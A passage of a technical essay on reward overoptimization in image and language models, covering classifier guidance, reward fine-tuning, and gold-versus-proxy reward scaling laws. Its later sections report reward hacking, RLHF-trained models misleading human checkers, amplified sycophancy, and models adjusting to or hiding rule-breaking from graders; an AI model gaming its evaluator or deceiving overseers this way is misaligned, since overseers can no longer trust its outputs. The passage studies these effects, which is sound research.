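A second doubt comes from Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. A classifier computes a raw score $h_j(x)$ for every class $j$ and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding the same function $g(x)$ to all the raw scores can change their gradients in any way one likes, yet leaves the classifier's predictions and its training loss exactly as they were. This is the proof behind Kawar and colleagues' doubts about ordinary classifiers, but they take it too far, because guidance uses the gradient of

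$$\log p(c|x) = h_c(x) - \log\sum_j e^{h_j(x)},$$

where both terms on the right increase by $g(x)$ and the change cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves distinguish the gradients of raw scores from the gradients of the loss, and only the former are arbitrary in this way.

A weaker version of the doubt remains. Suppose we add a fine ripple, $0.01\sin(1000z)$, to the raw score of one class, where $z$ is the brightness of some pixel. The score changes by at most 0.01, which hardly affects accuracy, but its slope changes by up to 10. Ordinary training does little to prevent such ripples, and the straight-line approximation fails where they occur. The best way to find out whether real classifiers have enough of them to spoil guidance is to harden the classifier and see what improves.

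### A hardened classifier

Kawar and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that had been altered to cause errors but kept their correct labels. They used the classifier design and diffusion model of Dhariwal and Nichol, on ImageNet at 128×128 pixels. They added noise to each training picture, then altered it in up to seven small steps to lower the classifier's score for the correct label, stopping as soon as the classifier got the label wrong.

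FID was 5.91 without guidance, 2.97 with the ordinary classifier and 2.85 with the hardened one. In the same order, precision was 0.70, 0.78 and 0.82, and recall was 0.65, 0.59 and 0.56. The ordinary classifier achieved about 96% of the hardened classifier's improvement in FID, so its gradients are unlikely to be mostly adversarial noise. Each classifier was used at the guidance scale that worked best for it, 0.5 for the ordinary one and 1 for the hardened one, so some of the difference in precision and recall comes from stronger guidance.

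Their sweep over guidance scales separates the two effects. (It puts the ordinary classifier's precision at a scale of 0.5 at 0.77 instead of 0.78.)

| Guidance scale | Precision, ordinary | Recall, ordinary | Precision, hardened | Recall, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
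| 2 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

At a precision of 0.77, the hardened classifier's recall is only 0.01 higher than the ordinary classifier's. To reach a precision of 0.86, the ordinary classifier needs a scale of 4 and its recall falls to 0.37, while the hardened one needs a scale of 2 and has a recall of 0.47. So the ordinary classifier's faults reduce recall only slightly when guidance is weak and more when it is strong, as Leo Gao would expect. But precision is still rising for both classifiers at the highest scale tested, so the faults only increase the recall lost in reaching a given level of fidelity.

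Kawar and colleagues also tried both classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes. FID was best at a scale of 0.125 for both, at 7.62 with the ordinary classifier and 7.58 with the hardened one, compared with 7.67 without guidance. At a scale of 0.5, both were worse than no guidance, at 7.87 and 7.79. Hardening the classifier lowered FID slightly but did not change the best scale, which suggests that classifier errors are not what makes FID worsen at high scales.

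Their survey is valuable because people, rather than networks, judged the pictures. Raters saw 200 pairs of pictures, each pair made from the same label and random seed, and chose the picture that was more realistic and fitted its description better. Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favored the hardened classifier's picture, 32.4% favored the ordinary classifier's, and the rest rated the two the same. By majority vote among raters who chose a side, the hardened classifier won 61.5% of pairs and lost 31.5%. With a threshold of 80% agreement, it won 21.5% and lost 8.5%, and the other 70% had no clear winner. Raters therefore did prefer the hardened classifier's pictures, but only modestly. The two classifiers again ran at different scales, and a rater who sees one pair at a time cannot notice that the stronger setting has reduced variety somewhat.

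### Guidance that fools the classifier

A standard classifier that has never seen noisy pictures makes a much worse guide. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), citing earlier work in *NatADiff*, report that guidance by a classifier without adversarial robustness usually produces coherent pictures that the classifier assigns to the requested class but that do not show it. Their explanation is that misclassified pictures often lie extremely close to ordinary ones. The diffusion model pulls each sample towards realistic pictures and the classifier pulls it towards the label, and the easiest way to satisfy both is an ordinary picture with an imperceptible flaw.

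Attackers do this deliberately. AdvDiff conditions the diffusion model on one class, then adds the gradient of the victim classifier's log-probability for a different class, which is the same term that classifier guidance uses. The resulting picture looks almost the same as the one the generator would have made without the added term, but the classifier gives it the attacker's label. Because the prior keeps every picture realistic, someone who judged the method by looking for monsters, as people did with the generated faces, would find nothing wrong.

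Dhariwal and Nichol's classifiers were harder to fool in this way, probably because training on noisy images acts as mild adversarial training. But they showed a similar weakness at a guidance scale of 1, where the classifier rated unconvincing images too highly. Adversarial training is still used for steering. For example, *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses it to keep a classifier's gradients meaningful.

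Collins and colleagues looked for mistakes that several classifiers share. They averaged the target classifier's output over rotated, cropped and shifted copies of the picture, which cancels much of the effect of imperceptible changes, and they steered the diffusion model towards pictures that mix features of both classes. These pictures fooled the target classifier about as often as earlier attacks did, but fooled other classifiers much more often. Classifiers often learn misleading cues, such as treating the sea as evidence of a shark, and different photo datasets contain the same cues. Guidance can therefore find errors peculiar to one classifier, which hardening should reduce, and errors that come from the data, as with the dumbbells.

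### Generators trained on a learned reward

Unlike guidance, fine-tuning changes the image generator's weights, as RLHF changes a language model's. Guidance and fine-tuning both produce images, so comparing them shows how much the results depend on the optimization method.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called DDPO. It treats each denoising step as a move in a game, scores only the finished picture, and makes the moves that led to high scores more likely. Like RLHF, it needs no gradient from the evaluator. They used no KL penalty and tried several rewards on Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model:

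- When they rewarded pictures that were hard to compress, the generator eventually lost all recognizable content and produced noise.
- When they rewarded pictures that were easy to compress, it removed backgrounds and smoothed whatever remained.
- When they rewarded a high score from an aesthetic predictor, trained on 176,000 human ratings, it turned naturalistic animals into artistic drawings.
- When they asked for a given number of animals and used a vision-language model to check the result, it learned to write the number into the picture. One picture of eight turtles carried the words "sixx ttutttas".

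The turtles are a clear case of an exploited evaluator. The noise results entirely from the choice of reward. File size is an exact measurement and noise really is hard to compress, so a more accurate evaluator would not help.

Black and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with guidance using the same aesthetic predictor. For the prompt "wolf", the average score was 5.95 for the original model, 6.14 with guidance and 6.63 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning raised the score more than three times as much. The guidance ran at recommended settings rather than the highest possible strength, so the result describes typical use and doesn't show how far guidance could raise the score. It suggests that guided images show so few signs of overoptimization partly because guidance often applies much less optimization pressure than fine-tuning.

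Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, used the evaluator's gradient to train the generator and reached high aesthetic scores over 200 times faster than DDPO. (They also report that the DDPO paper's original aesthetic results came from a faulty implementation, so its exact scores should be treated with some caution.) The pictures improved at first, then became nearly identical. Training on the Human Preference Score (HPS), a network trained on people's choices between pictures, made images more colorful and less like photographs. After training on a mixture of rewards, the generator really did improve at following the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes", from less than half the time to almost always. But it also added detail when the prompt called for a simpler style.

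Clark and colleagues took the near-identical pictures as a sign of deficient rewards. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves instead that maximizing expected reward causes this loss of variety, however good the reward is. Korbak and colleagues made the same point about text. The proof cannot explain why the pictures also become garish or distorted, because those changes depend on what the reward favors.

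One experiment produced images similar to the faces that started the dispute. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) used DDPO to fine-tune a generator of celebrity faces for higher scores from the aesthetic predictor. The average score rose from 5.11 to 5.58, and the new pictures clustered tightly around the original model's highest-scoring face. At that strength, optimization produced many versions of one attractive face that the original model could already generate. This effect is mild, but the gain in score was also small.

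*NormGuard* (2026) lists over-sharpening, color bias and unnatural lighting among the effects of training on HPS or on PickScore, another network fitted to human preferences. According to *GARDO* (2025), rewarding legible text in pictures lowered image quality. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that preference rewards led to recurring styles and colors, while rewards that a program can check led to worse damage, such as missing backgrounds. A KL penalty mostly delayed these faults. Runs with and without the penalty produced pictures with similar faults once they reached similar rewards.

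These papers often show only the better pictures. Black and colleagues hand-picked the last saved version of each model before it deteriorated, and *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) did the same for two of the methods it compared, DDPO and that of Clark and colleagues. This is sensible, since nobody would use the later versions, but published samples therefore show little of what happens when optimization continues past that point.

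### Independent scores as training continues

The closest equivalent to a gold-reward curve comes from training on one evaluator while tracking others. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, a preference model, and measured aesthetic scores for four prompts. The aesthetic score fell for one prompt, "four wolves in the park", within 25,000 reward queries. They judged the overoptimization neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

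*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test on Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model. The researchers trained it for about 3,000 steps on rewards for human preference, for the presence of the right objects, or for agreement with the prompt. Training on HPS, a human preference reward, raised aesthetic scores but lowered measures of whether the picture contained what the prompt asked for, and the metrics began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on object detection or prompt agreement produced plain scenes centered on one object, and preference and aesthetic scores fell. Several other evaluators showed no consistent trend.

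Other results are more favorable. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) reports scores for a newer version of Stable Diffusion trained on PickScore alone. PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.31 with a KL penalty and 23.41 without it. The aesthetic score rose from 5.39 to 5.92 with the penalty and 6.15 without it, and ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.28 and 1.24, respectively. The run without the penalty had a higher PickScore, the proxy reward, and a slightly lower ImageReward, but both runs beat the original model by a wide margin. PickScore and the aesthetic predictor both build on the same image network, CLIP, so agreement among these evaluators is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

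### Are the image failures adversarial?

In an adversarial failure, the score rises while independently measured quality falls. Classifier guidance does not show this up to a scale of 10, if quality means the fidelity of single pictures. Reward training shows it for some rewards but not others. *GARDO* uses a stricter definition, which requires a generator that maximizes the proxy to end up worse than the original model by the true reward. The noise and the lost backgrounds plausibly meet this definition. The models of Hong and colleagues do not, at least on the outside benchmark WISE, where the original model scored 0.36 for realism and the models trained on existing rewards scored between 0.41 and 0.49.

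The bad pictures also vary in how unusual they are under the prior. An ordinary generator is very unlikely to produce pure noise or misspelled numbers. Drawings, bright colors and plain backgrounds are common in the training data, so a prior would do little to prevent them, just as it does little to prevent padding in text. AdvDiff makes pictures that look typical but are still wrong.

Showing several evaluators the same bad pictures helps establish whether the errors were specific to one evaluator. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures, one sound and one with a structural fault, such as a duplicated limb or a human body merged with a bear's head. An evaluator choosing at random would score the sound picture higher half the time. HPS did so in 53% of pairs, counting ties as half, and ImageReward, the best of the eight existing evaluators, did so in 68%. The aesthetic predictor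 scored the faulty picture higher in 58% of pairs. This shared blind spot does not fit the adversarial pattern well. HPS barely penalizes extra limbs but does not reward them, so training on it gives the generator almost no reason to draw bodies correctly, which is closer to Yudkowsky's missing component than to an optical trick. Hong and colleagues describe the faults as reward hacking, but they show only that a measure of soundness failed to rise meaningfully during training, which is weaker evidence than a fall would be.

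Combining HPS with the object-detection reward made the gains steadier but did not remove the faults, as one would expect if neither evaluator detects them. Adding an evaluator for structural faults worked better. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled pictures to write instructions for a vision-language model to detect these faults, and the model ranked the structurally sound picture higher in 80% of pairs. When they added its score to HPS, realism on WISE rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. The repair was partial, but it needed few labels because faults such as a third arm are easy for people to see.

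## Gold reward against KL divergence in language models

In language models, gold reward rises and then falls as optimization against a learned reward gets stronger. Leo Gao's side of the dispute expected this, and Gao and colleagues found two short formulas that describe the curve well. Better evaluators raise the peak, but Aouad and colleagues later found that the gain grows very slowly with the amount of preference data. Both studies use one reward model to judge another, so neither can detect a fall in quality that doesn't lower the judging model's score.

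### One reward model judges another

Gao and colleagues took a reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, and treated its scores as the truth. This gold model has 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers written by a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better, so the labels contained no noise. They trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for checking. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers left out two smaller ones that barely beat chance and did not fit the trend.

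They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy using two methods, best-of-n and PPO (proximal policy optimization). PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that is common in RLHF and keeps each update small. The main PPO runs had no KL penalty.

The researchers shifted every reward model's scores so that the unoptimized language model's answers averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the unoptimized model's average.

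### Two formulas and their peaks

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, $d=\sqrt{D_{KL}}$. For small changes to a distribution, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Gold reward follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d),$$

for best-of-n and reinforcement learning respectively. The researchers fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for the two methods. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast gold reward rises and $\beta$ how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the price of drift in a KL penalty.)

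For best-of-n, the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The gain falls to zero at $d=\alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and therefore four times its KL divergence. One chart caption in the paper mistakenly gives $\alpha/2\beta$, the distance at which the score peaks, as the maximum score.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta-\beta\log d$, so the peak is at

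$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

Here the gain falls to zero at $e$ times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. The formula cannot be right very close to the prior, because its slope becomes infinite there. Gao and colleagues tried versions without this problem, but the simplest one extrapolated much worse and the others needed an extra coefficient.

The next table works through the best-of-n formula with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, which are round numbers chosen for illustration and not fitted values.

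| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gold reward peaks at $d=2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 reduces the gain by only 7%, and losing all of it would take about 200 billion samples for every prompt. With coefficients like these, best-of-n overoptimizes so slowly that the computing cost would make most people stop before they lost much of the gain.

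Reinforcement learning isn't slowed in this way, because a developer can keep training. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, gold reward peaks at 1.79 at a KL divergence of 20 nats and returns to zero at 148 nats.

In both formulas, gold reward falls without limit as $d$ grows. Gao and colleagues describe this as an unbounded loss and attribute it mostly to the proxy's errors on outputs unlike its training data. The unbounded fall is an extrapolation, though. A gold model has some lowest score among answers of any given length, so a real curve must eventually flatten, and the formulas don't predict where.

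### Why the square root appears

The square root has a theoretical explanation, which follows from the earlier proof that the tilted distribution is optimal. Write $\lambda$ for the price of drift, to keep it apart from the fitted $\beta$. That proof showed that no distribution can make expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence larger than $\lambda\log Z$. If the scores of the prior's outputs follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $\lambda\log Z = \mu + \sigma^2/2\lambda$. A distribution that is $K$ nats from the prior therefore satisfies

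$$E_\pi[r] - \mu \le \lambda K + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

for every positive $\lambda$. The right-hand side is smallest at $\lambda=\sigma/\sqrt{2K}$, which gives

$$E_\pi[r] - \mu \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

Mroueh (2024) proves in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that this ceiling holds whenever the tails of the score distribution are no heavier than a bell curve's. A better training algorithm cannot exceed it. Scores can exceed the ceiling when the tails are heavier, because very high scores are then less rare under the prior.

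The ceiling is fairly tight for best-of-n. At 1,000 samples it is a gain of 3.44 standard deviations, and the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution averages 3.24. The ceiling applies to any score, but proxy reward comes closer to it than gold reward does because the optimizer selects for proxy reward directly. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$, but they could not find a formula that predicted it well, so the simple laws describe only gold reward.

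### A prediction made in advance

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues did not measure the KL divergence. They calculated it from

$$D_{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which gives 5.9 nats for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000. They settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the extrapolated curve predicted the new gold scores accurately. This is better evidence than a good fit to existing data, since many curves that rise and bend over look alike until the decline begins. The reinforcement learning formula did not face the same test. The researchers checked that fits to the early part of each run extended to the later part, but they had chosen the formula after looking at the full curves.

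The expression for KL divergence is only an upper bound. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the example of a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. However many samples one draws, the divergence from the prior cannot exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, which is its value when the better answer is always chosen, but the expression gives 10 nats at 60,000 samples. They prove that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the likeliest answer, so the expression is accurate when every answer is very improbable.

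Long answers usually meet this condition, but short answers to factual questions may not. When they don't, the true KL divergence is smaller than the plotted value, so some best-of-n curves may be stretched horizontally. This does not undermine the advance prediction, which one can read as a prediction about the number of samples.

### Larger evaluators, more data, larger models

As the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, the fitted coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's size. In reinforcement learning, the same $\alpha$ worked for every proxy, while $\beta$ fell as proxy size increased. Small reductions in $\beta$ have large effects. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 to 41 nats and raises its height from 1.79 to 2.24.

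A better evaluator therefore allows more optimization and a better final result, but gold reward still peaks as long as $\beta$ is above zero. If the logarithmic trend continued indefinitely, $\beta$ would reach zero at some finite proxy size, but the experiment gives little reason to expect this in practice. Its largest proxy has the same architecture as the gold model and is half its size, so larger proxies would increasingly be copies of the gold model, and adding parameters alone can't produce such a copy of human judgment.

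More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, as Katja Grace's argument implies, though the coefficients followed no clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Guessing gives a validation loss (average error on held-out comparisons) of $\log 2$, about 0.693. With 2,000 comparisons the loss was 0.686. Training on the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

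Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same validation loss perform equally well under optimization, even if one is large and trained on little data and the other is small and trained on a lot. This matters to Leo Gao's own argument in the dispute, which distinguished accuracy on typical cases from accuracy under selection. The two are different, but in this experiment a proxy that did better on ordinary comparisons also tended to do better at 1,000 samples.

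The size of the language model had little effect on how much it exploited the reward model. A model with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, both very small by 2026 standards.

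### KL divergence cannot compare optimizers

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence from the prior than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Best-of-$n$ stays close to the prior, with a KL divergence that grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Each PPO update starts where the last one ended, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. On a chart of gold reward against KL divergence, PPO therefore seems to both improve and overoptimize more slowly.

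The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. PPO at first needs a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward then peaks higher. So PPO looks safer at a given KL divergence mostly because it raises the proxy reward less for the same divergence.

A language model can diverge far from its prior without getting better or worse. Suppose an answer contains 20 places where either of two synonyms would do, and the prior uses each half the time. A model that always uses the same one has a KL divergence of $20\log 2$, or 13.9 nats, from the prior. That is more than best-of-60,000 sampling produces, but no reader would notice a change in quality. A small divergence can also matter a great deal. If the prior gives a dangerous answer one time in 100, a model that always gives it has a divergence of only 4.6 nats.

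Since the tilted distribution gains the most proxy reward per nat of KL divergence, an optimizer that gains less per nat than best-of-n must be far from that distribution. Much of PPO's movement presumably resembles the synonyms. Actual PPO runs do not produce the distribution in the formula that RLHF shares with guidance, which limits how literally one can apply the formula. For the same reason, one cannot compare an image generator's guidance scale with a language model's KL divergence to determine which model tolerates more optimization.

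### How far more preference data goes

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues revisited the effect of data, for which Gao and colleagues had given no formula. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The gold model comes from a different model family, so its similarity to the proxies is less of a concern than in the earlier experiment.

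They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of real users' requests, about a third of which involve code, and sampled 600 answers to each. From these answers they formed 300 pairs per prompt and labelled them with the gold model. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 by training proxies on different numbers of prompts. They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n and an approximation to the tilted distribution that reweights those same answers. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain at any strength tested.

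That peak grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy, trained on noiseless labels and tested with best-of-n, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation between proxies ($R^2=0.992$), compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for growth in proportion to $M$. The pattern also held for the larger proxies, where the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve explained 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation with best-of-n.

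The evidence for the square root itself is weaker. Plain $\log M$ has an $R^2$ of 0.990 for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fits that proxy slightly better than the square root does, at 0.954 against 0.951. The two are hard to tell apart because $\log M$ only rises from 6.4 to 12.6 in the experiment, and over that range its square root departs from a straight line by at most about 4% of its total rise. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, the square root does fit better, by a statistically significant margin.

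The choice between the two laws makes little practical difference. The experiment multiplied the data by 500. Multiplying it by another 1,000, to 300 million comparisons, would add about 0.85 times as much gold reward as the first increase did under the square-root law, and about 1.1 times as much under the logarithmic law. Under either law, each further improvement requires multiplying the data. Because every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts.

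### Two limits on the gain

Aouad and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of selection. Imagine a large collection of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of them relevant. A developer sees $M$ comparisons and must then choose a relevant answer while staying within $K$ nats of the prior. The expected gain is at most

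$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ in this expression is the ceiling derived earlier, and the other term comes from the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to a given prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so they can do no better than choose the best of those $2pM$. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average.

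They also prove that this limit can be reached to within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ when $M$ is large. With $M$ comparisons, one can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and so rank them completely. If the KL budget is large enough, choosing the best relevant answer gives a gain of about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(p\sqrt{2M})}$. The factor of $\sqrt2$ arises because the square root around $2M$ roughly halves the logarithm.

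If the model is right, a developer with more comparisons can optimize further, increasing $K$ by the same amount as $\log M$. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats, or ten times as many samples in best-of-n.

The theory matches the experiment less closely than the high $R^2$ implies. In the theory, comparisons provide no information about answers that were not compared, but every test answer in the experiment was new, so the proxies could only succeed by generalizing from answers to other prompts. The fraction $p$ represents this ability, but Aouad and colleagues do not measure it. Real gold rewards are also not quite bell-shaped, since their distributions were skewed towards low scores in all four prompts the paper examined.

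The theory also does not predict a decline in gold reward. Its ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward, given the comparisons seen so far. An unfamiliar answer so scored gets an average score, and the expected gold reward of any choice equals its expected proxy reward. Under such a proxy, gold reward would level off with more optimization and stay there. Limited data therefore causes overoptimization only if the proxy is also overconfident about answers on which it has little data.

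It is unclear whether gold reward fell in the experiment. The largest number of samples, 8,192, corresponds to 8.0 nats, which lies between the two endpoints of Gao and colleagues' advance prediction. The appendix plots gold and proxy reward for proxies trained on 600, 4,800, 38,400 and 300,000 comparisons, but Aouad and colleagues do not discuss a decline in any of these plots. Their main measure is the highest gold reward within the range tested, which can be calculated whether the curve had peaked or was still rising at 8,192 samples. Their results are therefore good evidence that more data raises the best achievable quality, but add little to the evidence that quality later falls.

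### The same shape for a different reason

Some image results closely resemble the gold-reward curve. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans raised the guidance strength from 0 to 4 on ImageNet pictures. The Inception Score rose steadily from 82 to 421, while FID improved from 7.27 to 2.43 at a strength of 0.3 and then worsened to 21.5. This would be a clear case of overoptimization if the Inception Score were the proxy and FID the gold measure.

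But as with Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier guidance, the later worsening of FID may only reflect lost variety, which gold reward does not measure. The falling gold curve shows that individual outputs got worse. Ho and Salimans's pictures show hints of such damage, with colors that became saturated at a guidance strength of 3.

If 1,000 classes are equally common, conditioning on one class can raise a picture's probability by a factor of at most 1,000. Exact guidance at a scale of 1 therefore moves the distribution by a KL divergence of at most $\log 1000$, or 6.9 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 2,700 samples. Plain conditioning is thus not obviously weaker than the optimization in the language experiments, although KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods. Much of the difference in outcome probably comes from the upper limit on a classifier's score, which reward models usually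 lack.

The effect of evaluator size may also apply to image generators trained on a learned reward. *NormGuard* describes a method, RewardDance, that reduces reward hacking in these generators by using a larger reward model, as one would expect from the results of Gao and colleagues.

### What the gold model leaves out

Gao and colleagues published the winning answers to one riddle at different values of $n$. The riddle asks what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a muddled description of a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes damaging passing vehicles, with a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer highest of the three, but most people would say that the sponge is right and the other two are wrong.

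This is a single example, and Gao and colleagues warn that individual questions follow the trend less cleanly than averages do. It still shows how a synthetic experiment can count a loss as a gain. People's choices reflect a developer's intentions imperfectly, and the gold model reflects those choices imperfectly. The experiment measures only the additional mismatch between the gold model and the proxy, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation.

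Labellers' choices can differ greatly from what researchers intend. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project in which people compared summaries. The labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, so the model learned to copy. They rated its summaries highly, but the researchers thought them fairly poor. A gold model fitted to those labels would also have given the summaries high scores.

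Stiennon and colleagues reduced the problem by training their labellers closely and checking their work. The labellers then agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Such agreement does not guard against mistakes that both groups make, such as missing a false statement that only an expert would catch.

Disagreement between judges is easier to deal with than errors they share, because random errors average out over many comparisons and shared errors do not. Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of random errors by adding noise that changed 33.6% of the labels, more than the disagreement among Stiennon's researchers would imply. The relation with $\sqrt{\log M}$ became slightly less exact but still held.

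Optimization might also make such errors worse by teaching a model to persuade its judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using tasks with known answers. They gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten to check a program. After RLHF, people approved 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points more of the answers and 14.3 points more of the programs, but the share that was correct barely rose.

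These numbers are in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs in the code that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but the original study no longer gives a trustworthy estimate of how often ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead people.

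A model does not need to deceive anyone for a shared bias to grow. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives an exact expression for how optimization changes the frequency of any trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if answer $y$ has the trait and 0 if not, and let $w(y)$ be the exponential weight that the tilted distribution gives to $y$. Then

$$E_{\pi^*}[g] - E_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(g, w)}{E_{\pi_0}[w]}.$$

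A trait becomes more common whenever the prior's answers that have it get higher weights, on average, than those that don't. Suppose flattery appears in 10% of the prior's answers and adds 1 to the score, whatever else the answer contains. Flattery then rises to 23% of answers with a KL penalty coefficient of 1, 45% with 0.5, and 86% with 0.25. If the gold model learned the same preference for flattery from its labels, gold reward would rise with each of these increases, and the curve would show no peak.

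## Whether high-scoring bad text is adversarial

The bad text that RLHF produces is usually still readable. Some of its faults exaggerate things people like, such as detail and politeness, while others look like quirks of one reward model. Reward models also give very high scores to pure nonsense, but researchers found that nonsense by searching without a useful prior. Separately, a language model might manipulate its grader on purpose. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from late in one training run already adjust their behavior to their predictions of what the grader rewards, which a guided image generator cannot do.

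### Two meanings of "adversarial"

In research on image classifiers, an adversarial input exploits an error in a network. This doesn't require any intent on the optimizer's part. If answers with some odd phrase happen to score well, RLHF makes the phrase more common, just as it would a good argument. The adversarial pattern, in which an optimizer finds errors particular to its evaluator, is adversarial in this sense.

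In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) call an effect adversarial when a measure fails because of an agent whose goals differ from those of the person relying on the measure. Gao and colleagues mean the narrower case in which the language model itself actively manipulates the reward model. To do that deliberately, the language model must represent its evaluator in some way.

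A model can exploit a reward model's error without manipulating a grader, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a model that apologizes constantly because apologies scored well is exploiting an error, but it may have no representation of the reward model. A model that breaks a rule and hides this from a grader is manipulating the grader, even if every sentence it writes is ordinary.

### Four causes of a falling curve

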